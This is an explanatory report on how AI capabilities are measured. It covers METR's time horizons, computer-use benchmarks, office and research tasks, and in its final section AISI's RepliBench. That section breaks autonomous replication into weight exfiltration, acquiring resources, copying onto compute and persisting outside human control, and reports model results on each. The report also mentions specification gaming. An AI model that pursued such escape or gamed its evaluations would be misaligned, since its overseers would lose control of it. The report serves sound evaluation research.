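METR replaced its nearly exhausted suite with a new version, TH2, on 20 November 2026. The change came in a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), TH2 includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite, and tasks that are more open-ended. METR also tested the models on judgement tasks, and they did less well on these.

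The exponential trend continued. According to figures from The Information cited in Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or increases about tenfold per year. This doubling time falls between the two recent estimates from TH1.1, which were 4.3 months for the period since 2023 and 2.9 months for the period since 2024.

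The new figure is also consistent with the earlier ones. If Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from February, the best models would have reached about 46 hours by September, when ARC Prize tested Astra. But this is weak confirmation, because the same projection from Opus 4.6's confidence interval gives a range of about 20 to 250 hours.

Forecasters had expected shorter horizons. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was about 40 hours. By March she had raised her guess to more than 100 hours, though she doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to check it.

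Kinniment and colleagues also introduced a new modelling method, MCI, and published separate diagnostics for the time horizons. A better method can make fuller use of the results, but it can't replace missing data on how long the tasks take people. If two people attempted each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, they would need 3,200 hours of specialist work, even if nobody failed. Human times for the longest tasks therefore still have to be estimated, and errors in those estimates affect the recent trend most.

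Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relation between human time and difficulty may also change beyond the range of the old suite, whose longest tasks took about 30 hours. It could become steeper or flatten again, and a formula that assumes a straight line wouldn't detect either change.

Cotra gives a reason to expect a flat stretch. Several people can't usefully split up the work of debugging one small fault, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A month-long software project, by contrast, usually splits into parts that different people can work on separately, so its length comes largely from the amount of work rather than the difficulty of any part. METR already applies this reasoning to simple cases, counting a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

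If most long projects are like this, an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might soon manage projects of almost any size by splitting them up and keeping careful records. Its measured horizon would then rise sharply after a fairly small gain in ability. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because dividing a six-month project into parts that people can finish without understanding the whole might take two months. One of her colleagues proposes measuring long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need, which would count only the work that can't be done in parallel.

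## Time horizons by domain: computer use, driving and office work

METR's suite can't measure agents' time horizons outside software and research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (Kwa and Cheng, July 2025) estimates a separate horizon for each of nine existing benchmarks, which cover mathematics contests, science questions, programming, computer use and self-driving cars, among other things. Each horizon is a score for one domain only.

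### Horizons from published scores

Kwa and Cheng ran almost no new tests. They used METR's curve, with an addition for multiple-choice questions, where an agent can score by guessing. If *h* is the agent's horizon, *t* the time a person needs, β the slope and *c* the chance of guessing correctly, then

$$P(\text{success}) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Kwa and Cheng could estimate both the horizon and the slope for some benchmarks, those that publish a result for every task or at least for easy, medium and hard groups. Most benchmarks publish only an average, which isn't enough to determine both. For these, Kwa and Cheng assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on METR's original suite, and searched for the horizon at which the curve predicts the published average.

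Suppose a benchmark has three tasks, which take people 1, 4 and 16 minutes, and an agent scores 70% with no possibility of guessing.

| Horizon tried | 1-minute task | 4-minute task | 16-minute task | Predicted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 77% | 50% | 23% | 50% |
| 13 minutes | 90% | 74% | 46% | 70% |
| 32 minutes | 95% | 86% | 65% | 82% |

The agent's horizon is therefore about 13 minutes. The assumed slope has little effect here, since a slope of 1.2 would give about 10 minutes, but it has a large effect when the horizon is far from the task lengths. For example, if every task takes two minutes and the agent scores 90%, the horizon is 7 minutes with a slope of 1.2, 25 minutes with a slope of 0.6, and more than five hours with a slope of 0.3.

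When Kwa and Cheng tried the shortcut on METR's own suite, the resulting horizons were always within a factor of two of the originals and usually within 25%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the shortcut overstated the growth because the true slope is much steeper than 0.6.

The human times are rougher than METR's. Kwa timed himself on 28 problems from one mathematics set and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, he used his times on similar problems from when he was preparing for job interviews. Where people often failed, he and Cheng divided the time by the success rate to get the expected time until somebody succeeds. Nguyen and Fithian ask whether the tester has measured human time well, and these methods are only weak evidence of that. An error of a factor of two or three in any one horizon wouldn't be surprising.

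Driving needed a different method. Kwa and Cheng counted an hour of driving in which the human never had to take over as success at an hour-long task. They took the average distance between takeovers from a website that collects reports from Tesla owners, and converted it to minutes at typical speeds. If a takeover is equally likely at every moment and the average gap between takeovers is *k* minutes, the chance of driving for *t* minutes without one is

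$$P(\text{no takeover}) = e^{-t/k}$$

The chance of completing a trip of length *t* without a takeover falls to 50% when *t* is 0.69*k*, where *k* is the average time between takeovers. A car that averages 100 minutes between takeovers therefore has a 50% horizon of 69 minutes. Few people would want a car that fails on half of its 69-minute trips, and the same car's 99.9% horizon is only six seconds.

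### Levels and growth rates

In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models in 2025 had time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more. In visual computer use, where an agent operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, or roughly two minutes.

The growth rates were much closer together. Horizons in the first group doubled every two to six months, and those in computer use grew at a similar rate. Computer use therefore seemed to follow the same trend with a delay of almost two years, the time needed to close a fiftyfold gap at a doubling time of four months. Tesla's cars were the exception, with a doubling time of about 20 months. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 1.5 in a year, compared with 16 for mathematics contests, where it doubles every three months.

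The driving result may reflect Tesla more than the whole domain. Kwa and Cheng think Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the figures they would need to compare the two. Tesla owners may also switch the system on only where they expect it to work well.

None of the domains showed growth clearly slower than exponential. This supports METR's trend, but all the evidence except the driving data comes from benchmarks in a limited range of domains. Kwa and Cheng point out that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that their data barely cover the main skills of either.

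### What OSWorld measures

The estimate of a short time horizon for visual computer use comes mainly from OSWorld, which the XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released in 2024. Each of its 361 tasks gives the agent an instruction and a computer running Linux. In one task, the agent must duplicate the last two slides of a presentation, and in another it must fill the background layer of an image with green. A program checks the computer's final state. Human testers solved 72% of the tasks, and the median task took them about two minutes.

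Epoch AI went through every task and found that many need little use of the screen. About 15% need only a terminal. In another 30%, the agent can replace much of the clicking with a Python script, for example to fill in blank cells in a spreadsheet. This works because the tasks are graded only on the result. An agent that could barely use a mouse might therefore pass a large share of the tasks, and agents with tools for running code did score considerably higher than those without.

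OSWorld is supposed to represent computer use as opposed to programming, but better programming can raise an agent's score, which complicates the comparison between domains. A company that wants to automate an old accounting program with no scripting interface would learn more from a separate score for the tasks that require using the screen.

Some of the difficulty comes from flaws in the tasks rather than from using a computer. One instruction asks the agent to align "the first textbox" on a slide to the right, and Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether it was too vague to be fair. They also judged that about 10% of the tasks had serious errors and that about another 10% depended on live websites, which can change. XLANG Lab revised most of the instructions in July 2025 and has kept correcting them, so better instructions may explain part of any rise in scores since then.

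Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain why computer-use horizons were so short in 2025. OSWorld had examined 550 failures and found such clicks in more than 75% of them, often after the agent had planned the right steps. If this was the main cause, the agents lacked one component rather than a general ability to do computer work. But Kwa and Cheng noted that horizons were also short on WebArena, where the agent can read a web page's underlying text and has less need to find things by sight.

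### Whether the gap has closed

Agents now score higher than the human testers did on the original tasks. In May 2025 the best agent scored 42.5%, and Ho (2025) expected scores above 85% by the end of the year (*Where's my ten minute AGI?*). Developers' figures put Claude Opus 4.8 at 83.4% and Claude Fable 5 at 85.0% in June 2026 (R&D World, 2026). By August the top agent had reached 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). If about a tenth of the tasks are still faulty, the benchmark has little room left to measure further improvement.

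*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes XLANG Lab's successor benchmark, which has 108 much longer tasks, with a median human time of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files a travel expense claim. It has to follow a tutorial, collect receipts from email and a bank's website, find an employee number in an old report, notice a new email that changes the claim, and ask the user about an inconsistency. The grader checks an average of 27 points per task. The binary score counts only tasks in which the agent gets every point right, while the partial score gives credit for each correct point.

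Claude Opus 4.8 got a binary score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. Newer models have done better, and the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page lists Claude Opus 5 with a binary score of 44.3% and a partial score of 77.7%. The two kinds of score are easy to confuse. OpenAI announced a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which Steel.dev, a site that tracks such results, lists as a partial score on a subset of the tasks. A reader who compared it with Opus 5's binary score would see a large lead that may not exist.

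Kwa and Cheng's shortcut can turn these scores into rough time horizons. The estimates below treat every task as having the median length. For the original OSWorld, they use 2.8 minutes instead of two to allow for human failures, and for OSWorld 2.0, they use the binary score.

| Model | Benchmark | Score | Rough 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld | 83.4% | 18 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld 2.0 | 20.6% | 20 minutes |
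| Claude Opus 5 | OSWorld 2.0 | 44.3% | 74 minutes |

The first two rows agree closely partly by luck, because a different slope would raise one estimate and lower the other. Still, it is encouraging that two benchmarks whose task lengths differ more than thirtyfold don't produce wildly different estimates for the same model.

Time horizons are still much shorter in computer use than in software. METR put the software horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a slightly older model than Opus 4.8, at about 12 hours, which is 36 times Opus 4.8's 20 minutes in computer use. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish software tasks that take about a 40-hour working week, which is 32 times Opus 5's 74 minutes. These ratios are a little below the 40 to 100 of 2025, but the estimates are too crude to show that the gap has narrowed. OSWorld 2.0's binary score is also strict, and a more lenient pass mark would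 shrink the gap. The computer-use horizon has grown from about two minutes to more than an hour in around 16 months, doubling roughly every three months. The two domains therefore seem to have advanced at about the same pace, as Kwa and Cheng's data suggested they would.

### Where length does not predict success

A time horizon makes sense only if longer tasks are harder for the agent. Kwa and Cheng left a benchmark out of their main comparison if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25. Below that slope, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than about 1.28.

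Video understanding failed this test. On Video-MME, a set of questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on clips under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending this decline to 50% gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, far longer than any video in the set. The decline may be gentle because much of a long video is irrelevant to the question. Kwa and Cheng checked this by running GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which records how much of each video is relevant to the question. The success rate fell by less than one percentage point for each doubling of the relevant footage, a slope they couldn't distinguish from zero.

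The number of steps needed to answer a question about a video may not grow with the video's length. An agent repairing a program may have to get many steps right, so a longer task gives it more chances to fail. But a question about a film may need the same two or three scenes whether the film lasts ten minutes or an hour. Video length is also a poor estimate of how long a person would need to answer, because a person can skip through the video.

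SWE-Lancer uses freelance software jobs with real prices, but a job's price range had no significant relation to the success of OpenAI's o1 model. This surprised Kwa and Cheng, since the work resembles other software benchmarks on which human time predicts success well. A client may pay more because a job is urgent or the company is rich, neither of which makes the code harder to write. Kwa and Cheng recommend reporting a plain success rate, or the share of the money an agent earns, instead of a "task value horizon". In Nguyen and Fithian's terms, predictiveness fails in both cases, and more precise data on length or price wouldn't help.

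### Office tasks and the flat curve

The largest test of the relation outside software comes from Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They took tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and kept those on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote short, self-contained examples of each task, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them in up to 700 words.

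People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A rating of 7 means that a manager would accept the answer without edits, 8 that it matches an average worker's, and 9 that it is better. The sample has 60,845 ratings of answers to 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. By the raters' estimates, half of the examples would take a person more than 2.75 hours.

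Models produced acceptable answers 60% of the time, and length made little difference. With *t* in minutes, the fitted curve is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.02 - 0.27\log_{10} t$$

Mertens and colleagues found a slope of 0.27 per tenfold increase in task length, so a task ten times as long lowers a 60% chance of success by only 6.6 points. METR measures slope per doubling, and a tenfold increase is 3.32 doublings, so the equivalent slope is 0.08. That is far flatter than the 0.6 typical of METR's suite and well below Kwa and Cheng's cutoff of 0.25. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, the slope was 1.08 per tenfold increase, four times as steep as on their own data.

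A flat curve makes the 50% horizon unstable because a small vertical shift moves the crossing point a long way sideways. Raising an agent's success rate from 50% to 55% adds 0.2 to the log odds, which multiplies the horizon by

$$2^{\,0.2/\beta}$$

With METR's slope of 0.6, this comes to 1.26, so a two-hour horizon becomes about two and a half hours. With a slope of 0.08, it comes to about 5.5, and two hours becomes 11. The curves for the three quality standards give a more extreme illustration:

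| Standard | Overall success rate | 50% horizon from the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable without edits | 60.0% | 100 hours |
| At least an average worker's quality | 49.7% | 2.6 hours |
| Better than an average worker's | 27.0% | 0.2 seconds |

The same answers yield a time horizon of two and a half working weeks or a fraction of a second, depending on the success rate the reader requires. The horizons are therefore nearly meaningless, although the success rates are informative.

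Growth rates have the same problem. The best models' success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% to 70% between the spring of 2024 and the summer of 2025. Measured in time horizons, this steady progress becomes a doubling every 2.7 months, faster than METR's quickest estimate for software. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate. The problem also affects the doubling times for computer use, which depend on an assumed slope. If the true slope were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the same scores would imply twice as many doublings a year.

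Office work may have fewer steps that depend on one another than programming does, and Mertens and colleagues suggest something similar. This probably isn't the full explanation, because their slope for computer and mathematical occupations was 0.29, about the same as for the whole sample. The form of the test probably matters at least as much as the occupation. A program either runs or doesn't, but a rater may miss a fatal mistake in a 700-word plan. The examples also contain all the necessary information, so if a task takes a person 20 hours because they have to find documents and talk to colleagues, the model can skip much of that work.

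Errors in the estimated times could flatten the curve too. Nobody timed the work, and nearly all the raters estimated its length after they had read the answers. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR's results, and they consider an error that large implausible. Smaller errors could still explain part of the difference.

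The study is a good measure of whether experienced workers find short written answers acceptable. It doesn't test agents, because the models answered once and didn't open files or use software. Epoch AI set a more demanding test in November 2026, when it gave tasks from its own staff's work to six models, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

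### What a gap between domains can mean

A low score in one domain may come from a single weak component. The median OSWorld task takes six actions. If an agent gets each action right 80% of the time and never recovers from an error, it completes 26% of such tasks. Raising its accuracy to 97% lifts the score to 83%. Better visual perception could produce that jump without any improvement in the agent's planning, and the result would look like a sudden advance in computer use.

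Fixing one weakness in an agent can also reveal another. An agent that gets 97% of its actions right would almost never get through 300 without an error, and the strongest agents often need that many on OSWorld 2.0. To succeed on long tasks, agents therefore have to notice and repair their mistakes, but they devoted less than 7% of their effort to this. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes most failures to lost instructions, missed messages, wrong guesses and skipped checks, rather than to poor control of the screen, such as the inaccurate clicks found in the earlier study. These weaknesses are more likely than inaccurate clicks to affect other long tasks.

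A single time horizon for computer use would hide differences in agents' strengths within the domain. GPT-5.5 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on tasks that need visual precision (51.2% to 43.9%) but lower on tasks that require knowing when to consult the user (43.1% to 52.0%).

High scores also need careful interpretation. Ho cites Tamay Besiroglu's calculation that computers in the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days if researchers had chosen chess as their domain. Those programs could only play chess, so their long horizons were not evidence of general ability. Today's models are far broader, and their similar horizons in mathematics, science and software are some evidence of that. But the horizons could also be similar because these domains share many features, such as problems set out in text and answers that developers can check automatically during training.

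A tester can look for the cause of a gap by supplying what an agent seems to lack. If the agent does much better when software describes the screen to it in words, perception was a large part of the problem, and a better vision system might close the gap quickly. If its score barely changes, the weakness is elsewhere and may show up in other domains.

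## AI research tasks: work that cannot be checked automatically

Even within one domain, tasks differ in how quickly and reliably someone can check the result. A program can test in seconds whether a function returns the right number. Choosing a good research question is a judgement task, so experts have to assess the result, often long afterwards.

AI research includes some work that can be checked automatically and some that cannot. In the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest, entrants train a small language model to a set quality as fast as they can, and a program measures the result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists an experiment in which agents beat the human baseline on this task. But researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. Many forecasts of explosive AI progress assume that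 agents will soon make these decisions too.

### The argument from automatic grading

Critics of agent benchmarks often argue that the scores overstate what agents can do when feedback is slow or unclear. The argument has four premises:

1. Benchmarks consist mostly of tasks that a program can grade quickly.
2. AI companies train their models by reinforcement learning on tasks of this kind, because the training needs a verdict on a huge number of attempts.
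3. The skill that models gain in this way carries over only partly to judgement tasks.
4. Real work contains a larger share of judgement tasks than the benchmarks do.

Kirgis and colleagues list six benchmarks of AI research and engineering. Programs score five of them, and a language model with a marking scheme scores the sixth. Transformer points out that METR named automatic scoring as one of five systematic differences between its own tasks and real ones. Naam describes the result as a selection bias towards clear-cut tasks.

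Let *w* be the share of checkable tasks in a battery and *u* their share in the real work. If an agent succeeds at a fraction *s*<sub>V</sub> of checkable tasks and *s*<sub>J</sub> of judgement tasks, the battery overstates its success at the work by

$$(w-u)\,(s_V-s_J)$$

Suppose that 95% of a battery's tasks can be checked automatically but only half of real research tasks can, and that an agent succeeds at 80% of checkable tasks and 30% of tasks that need judgement. The agent would score 77.5% on the battery but succeed at 55% of the real tasks, so the battery would overstate its success rate by 22.5 percentage points. This assumes that the battery's tasks are otherwise like the real ones.

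There is no overstatement if either bracketed term is zero. For AI research, the first term is uncertain because, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving a well-defined number. If nearly all of it depends on improving a well-defined number, a set of automatically checkable tasks represents the work quite well.

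"Slow" and "unclear" feedback are also separate problems:

| | Experts would agree on the result | Experts often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Quick to check | Does the repaired code pass its tests? | Is this short philosophical argument any good? |
| Slow to check | Does a new training method beat the old one? | Is this research direction worth a year's work? |

Slow feedback can make research hard even when a program measures the result. A model in a speedrun can try many small changes and keep those that help. If each trial took days and cost thousands of dollars, the model would have to choose its trials well.

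### Messy and tidy tasks

METR tested a mild version of the argument in 2025. In the paper that introduced the time horizon, Kwa, West and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 properties that tend to make real work harder than a test. These include a limited resource, an environment that changes during the task, and the need to coordinate with others in real time. A task's messiness score is the number of these properties it has.

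In the study, agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict. Each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. But success rates improved at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks.

Even the messiest of these tasks were fairly tidy. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, while Kwa, West and colleagues put "write a good research paper" between 9 and 15. A program could also grade every task. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about work that no program can grade.

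### METR's judgement tasks

METR's report of 20 November 2026 extended the time horizon to longer tasks. Newsroom America, summarising coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the report's judgement tasks, both relevant to automating AI research.

In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These judgments can both be true if the bar marks competent work and a useful evaluation is one that METR would want to run. In that case, the designs had improved a good deal but did not yet save METR any work.

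A count of useful designs stays at zero while models improve from hopeless to nearly good enough, and then may rise suddenly. A graded rating shows the improvement earlier, but it doesn't show whether a manager should delegate the job. Either result is hard to interpret without a human comparison, because experienced researchers also discard many of each other's ideas.

The other task, scoring philosophical arguments, did have a human comparison, and models fell short of human performance. METR probably used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset of rated arguments that METR had also used in September 2026 to test Claude Opus 5.5. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, says LMCA contains more than a thousand arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety.

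A test like this has no answer key except people's opinions, which limits how high anyone can score. If two experts' ratings correlate at ρ and their errors are independent, a flawless judge would correlate with one expert's ratings at only

$$\sqrt{\rho}$$

If two experts' ratings correlate at ρ = 0.5, a flawless judge's ratings would correlate with either expert's at 0.71. Disagreement among experts therefore explains why a model can't get a perfect score, but not why it does worse than a person, since the same noise lowers the person's score. Averaging several experts' ratings reduces the noise.

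Averaging the experts' judgments does not correct for opinions they share. If they all underrate a certain style of argument, a model that has learned to do the same will score higher than one that rates it correctly. A low score on such a test is good evidence that a model disagrees with the experts more than they disagree with one another, but it is evidence of worse reasoning only to the extent that the experts can be trusted.

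### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on the whole research process, from an open question to a finished paper, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that isn't yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't have seen the answer in training, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

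The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other looked for a way to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives an unfamiliar kind of data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional funds for GPUs and full web access. It received no hints about promising approaches.

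| Criterion | Personas paper | Tables paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. People had to fix only one technical fault, a bug in the harness. Before the runs, nine of the 11 project collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

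The agents' choices about what to investigate were much worse. They started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' first ideas, but within ten hours they had dropped the most ambitious ones after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The tables agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. One of the paper's authors called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

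Each agent could also send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the written paper. The reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the same objections as the human graders did later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at doing it, in which case an AI reviewer could supply the quick verdicts needed for reinforcement learning. But these two papers don't show whether the reviewer can recognize good research, because a reviewer that rejected every paper would also have been right about both.

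Two papers are a very small sample. An agent whose work deserved acceptance half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The grades are more informative than the pass/fail results, because both were far below the threshold and the graders were confident in them. But the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question.

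Conference reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Grading a newcomer's six-day attempt alongside the agent's would make the comparison fairer. METR did something similar when it had maintainers review human-written fixes along with AI-written ones. The short deadline probably wasn't the main problem, though, since the agents abandoned their best ideas days before it.

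### Other explanations for the low scores

The length of the tasks could explain some of these failures. Research projects take people weeks or months, while most benchmark tasks take minutes or hours, so comparing the two mixes the effects of unclear feedback and length. Both of the agents' papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which a program could have checked instantly. The agents also ignored explicit rules about how long to explore and how often to ask for reviews. Agents generally tend to lose track of instructions on long tasks, as they did on OSWorld 2.0.

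One of METR's tests separates the two effects a little better. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. On an open-ended research task, the same model chose poorly which measures of success and which information to prioritise. The checkable tasks in this comparison were difficult too. But METR was comparing many software tasks with one research task, and the model also sometimes misread subtle instructions in the software tasks.

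Poor prompting or an unsuitable harness could also have lowered the scores, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated one of their two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and saw nearly all the same failures. This makes the harness a less likely cause, though a single repetition can't rule it out.

The case for untapped ability is stronger when it comes to judging arguments. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* finds that simple fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, makes models better at evaluating conceptual reasoning. Most of the improvement was in recognising poor critiques, many of them written by models. The improvement persisted when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the trained model wasn't relying only on style. Testing a model with an ordinary prompt can therefore underestimate how well it could judge weak arguments,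 but there is less evidence of hidden skill at telling a good argument from an excellent one.

These studies also did not test the latest models. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* compares models in a contest to train an image classifier quickly. Opus 4.8, the main model in Kirgis and colleagues' study, mostly made small adjustments to an existing solution, while Fable introduced new ideas. A newer agent might therefore write a better paper, but the contest gives quick feedback on every idea, so it is weak evidence about research in which each trial is slow and expensive.

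In September 2026, METR still thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. But it considered the model substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of the model's speedrun result and information from Anthropic.

### What sped up

If the second and third premises are right, then when AI companies began to use much more reinforcement learning in 2024, progress should have accelerated most on the kinds of task they trained on. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) partly tests this. It fitted eight growth curves to the earlier results on each of four measures of capability, then checked how well each curve predicted the later results.

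Three of the measures had accelerated: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fit all three best, with the reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast. These measures lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. They also overlap in content, so they aren't independent evidence of acceleration.

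The fourth measure, based on the machine learning problems in WeirdML, had not accelerated. A program grades WeirdML, so a lack of automatic grading cannot explain the difference. Epoch AI suggests that the cause may be WeirdML's unusual setup, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and which developers haven't focused on in training. If so, progress depends on whether developers have trained models for a task, and automatic grading matters because it makes that training easier.

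WeirdML has only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed an acceleration there. None of the four measures consists of judgement tasks, so the analysis doesn't show how fast models are improving at them. It is still decent evidence that recent progress was uneven, and it gives a good reason not to extrapolate the fast trends to judgement tasks.

### A lasting gap or a delay

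Todd argues that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, because checkability is a matter of degree and the usual training methods still work on these tasks, only more slowly. Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

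A single test can't settle this. Suppose an agent's log odds of success on checkable tasks rise by 1 a year, while its log odds on judgement tasks start 2 lower and rise either just as fast or half as fast.

| Year | Checkable tasks | Judgement tasks, same speed | Judgement tasks, half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12% | 12% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 18% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% | 27% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 50% |

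If progress on judgement tasks is equally fast, they stay two years behind. If it is half as fast, the delay grows from two years to four. The two cases are identical in year 0 and only 9 points apart a year later. Even a tester who knew exactly where the agents started would need nearly 200 independent tasks to have an 80% chance of telling the cases apart then, at the 5% significance level. Experts would also have to grade each task, and Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because careful grading took days.

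The evidence on growth is limited and mixed. Kwa, West and colleagues found similar progress on messy and tidy tasks, which is consistent with a delay. METR's ratings of evaluation design improved within a year, which rules out a standstill, but labels such as "borderline above the bar" can't be used to calculate a rate. Naam, however, found slow growth in OpenAI's internal figures.

Small differences in growth wouldn't mean much anyway, since the trend that METR measured became steeper when it merely revised its suite.

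A better comparison would use pairs of tasks that take people equally long and need similar knowledge, but differ in how easily someone can check the result. The same graders would score several generations of models, without knowing which model produced each answer, and would also score some human work. If performance on the hard-to-check tasks stayed a constant number of years behind, the gap would be a fixed delay. If the gap kept growing, forecasts based on checkable tasks would become less accurate for research over time.

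Researchers could also test the third premise directly, by training a model further on checkable tasks alone and measuring its judgement before and after. A large improvement would mean that skill on checkable tasks transfers to judgement, and that judgement will probably improve some time after coding and mathematics do. If judgement hardly improved, progress on it would depend on human ratings or on AI judges good enough to replace them. The fine-tuning result suggests that AI judges can recognise weak arguments, but agents would also need a judge that can recognise excellent research, and experts often disagree about which research is excellent.

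## RepliBench: measuring autonomy through its components

Autonomous replication, the ability of an AI system to copy itself and keep the copies running without human help, is hard to test because a full success would be the accident that the test is meant to warn about. In 2023, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center set out the idea as a cluster of abilities: acquiring resources, making copies and adapting to new challenges. Nobody can responsibly release an agent on the open internet to see how many of these it has.

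The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore tests the parts separately. Its *RepliBench*, published in 2025, is a restricted score that counts component behaviours. For example, an agent gets credit for starting a copy of a model on a new machine even if it could never have paid for the machine.

### How AISI divided the capability

AISI adapted fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an accident and work backwards to the failures that could combine to cause it. In this case the accident is a system that replicates across the internet. AISI concluded that this takes four capabilities, and kept subdividing them until it reached pieces it could test. It ended up with 20 evaluations, each a family of related tasks. (AISI's post gives the total number of tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another.)

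| Component | What the agent has to do | Results in spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Get its own trained network out of a controlled environment | Struggled against more realistic defences |
| Obtaining resources | Acquire money or computing power | Good with cloud providers' websites and cryptocurrency payments, some success at persuading simulated people to give money, none at identity checks |
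| Replicating onto compute | Set up working copies of itself on other machines | Weak, especially when building a robust set-up from scratch |
| Persistence | Keep its access to those machines and stay out of human control | Weak |

The tasks run in a sealed-off environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible. AISI reports pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The best of the seven models it tested scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families. With only the hardest variants, it scored above 50% on nine families.

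Pass@10 is a generous measure because an agent that succeeds in only 7% of independent attempts has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. It is appropriate for a step the agent can retry without consequence, but it overstates the agent's ability on any step where a failed attempt would get the agent noticed.

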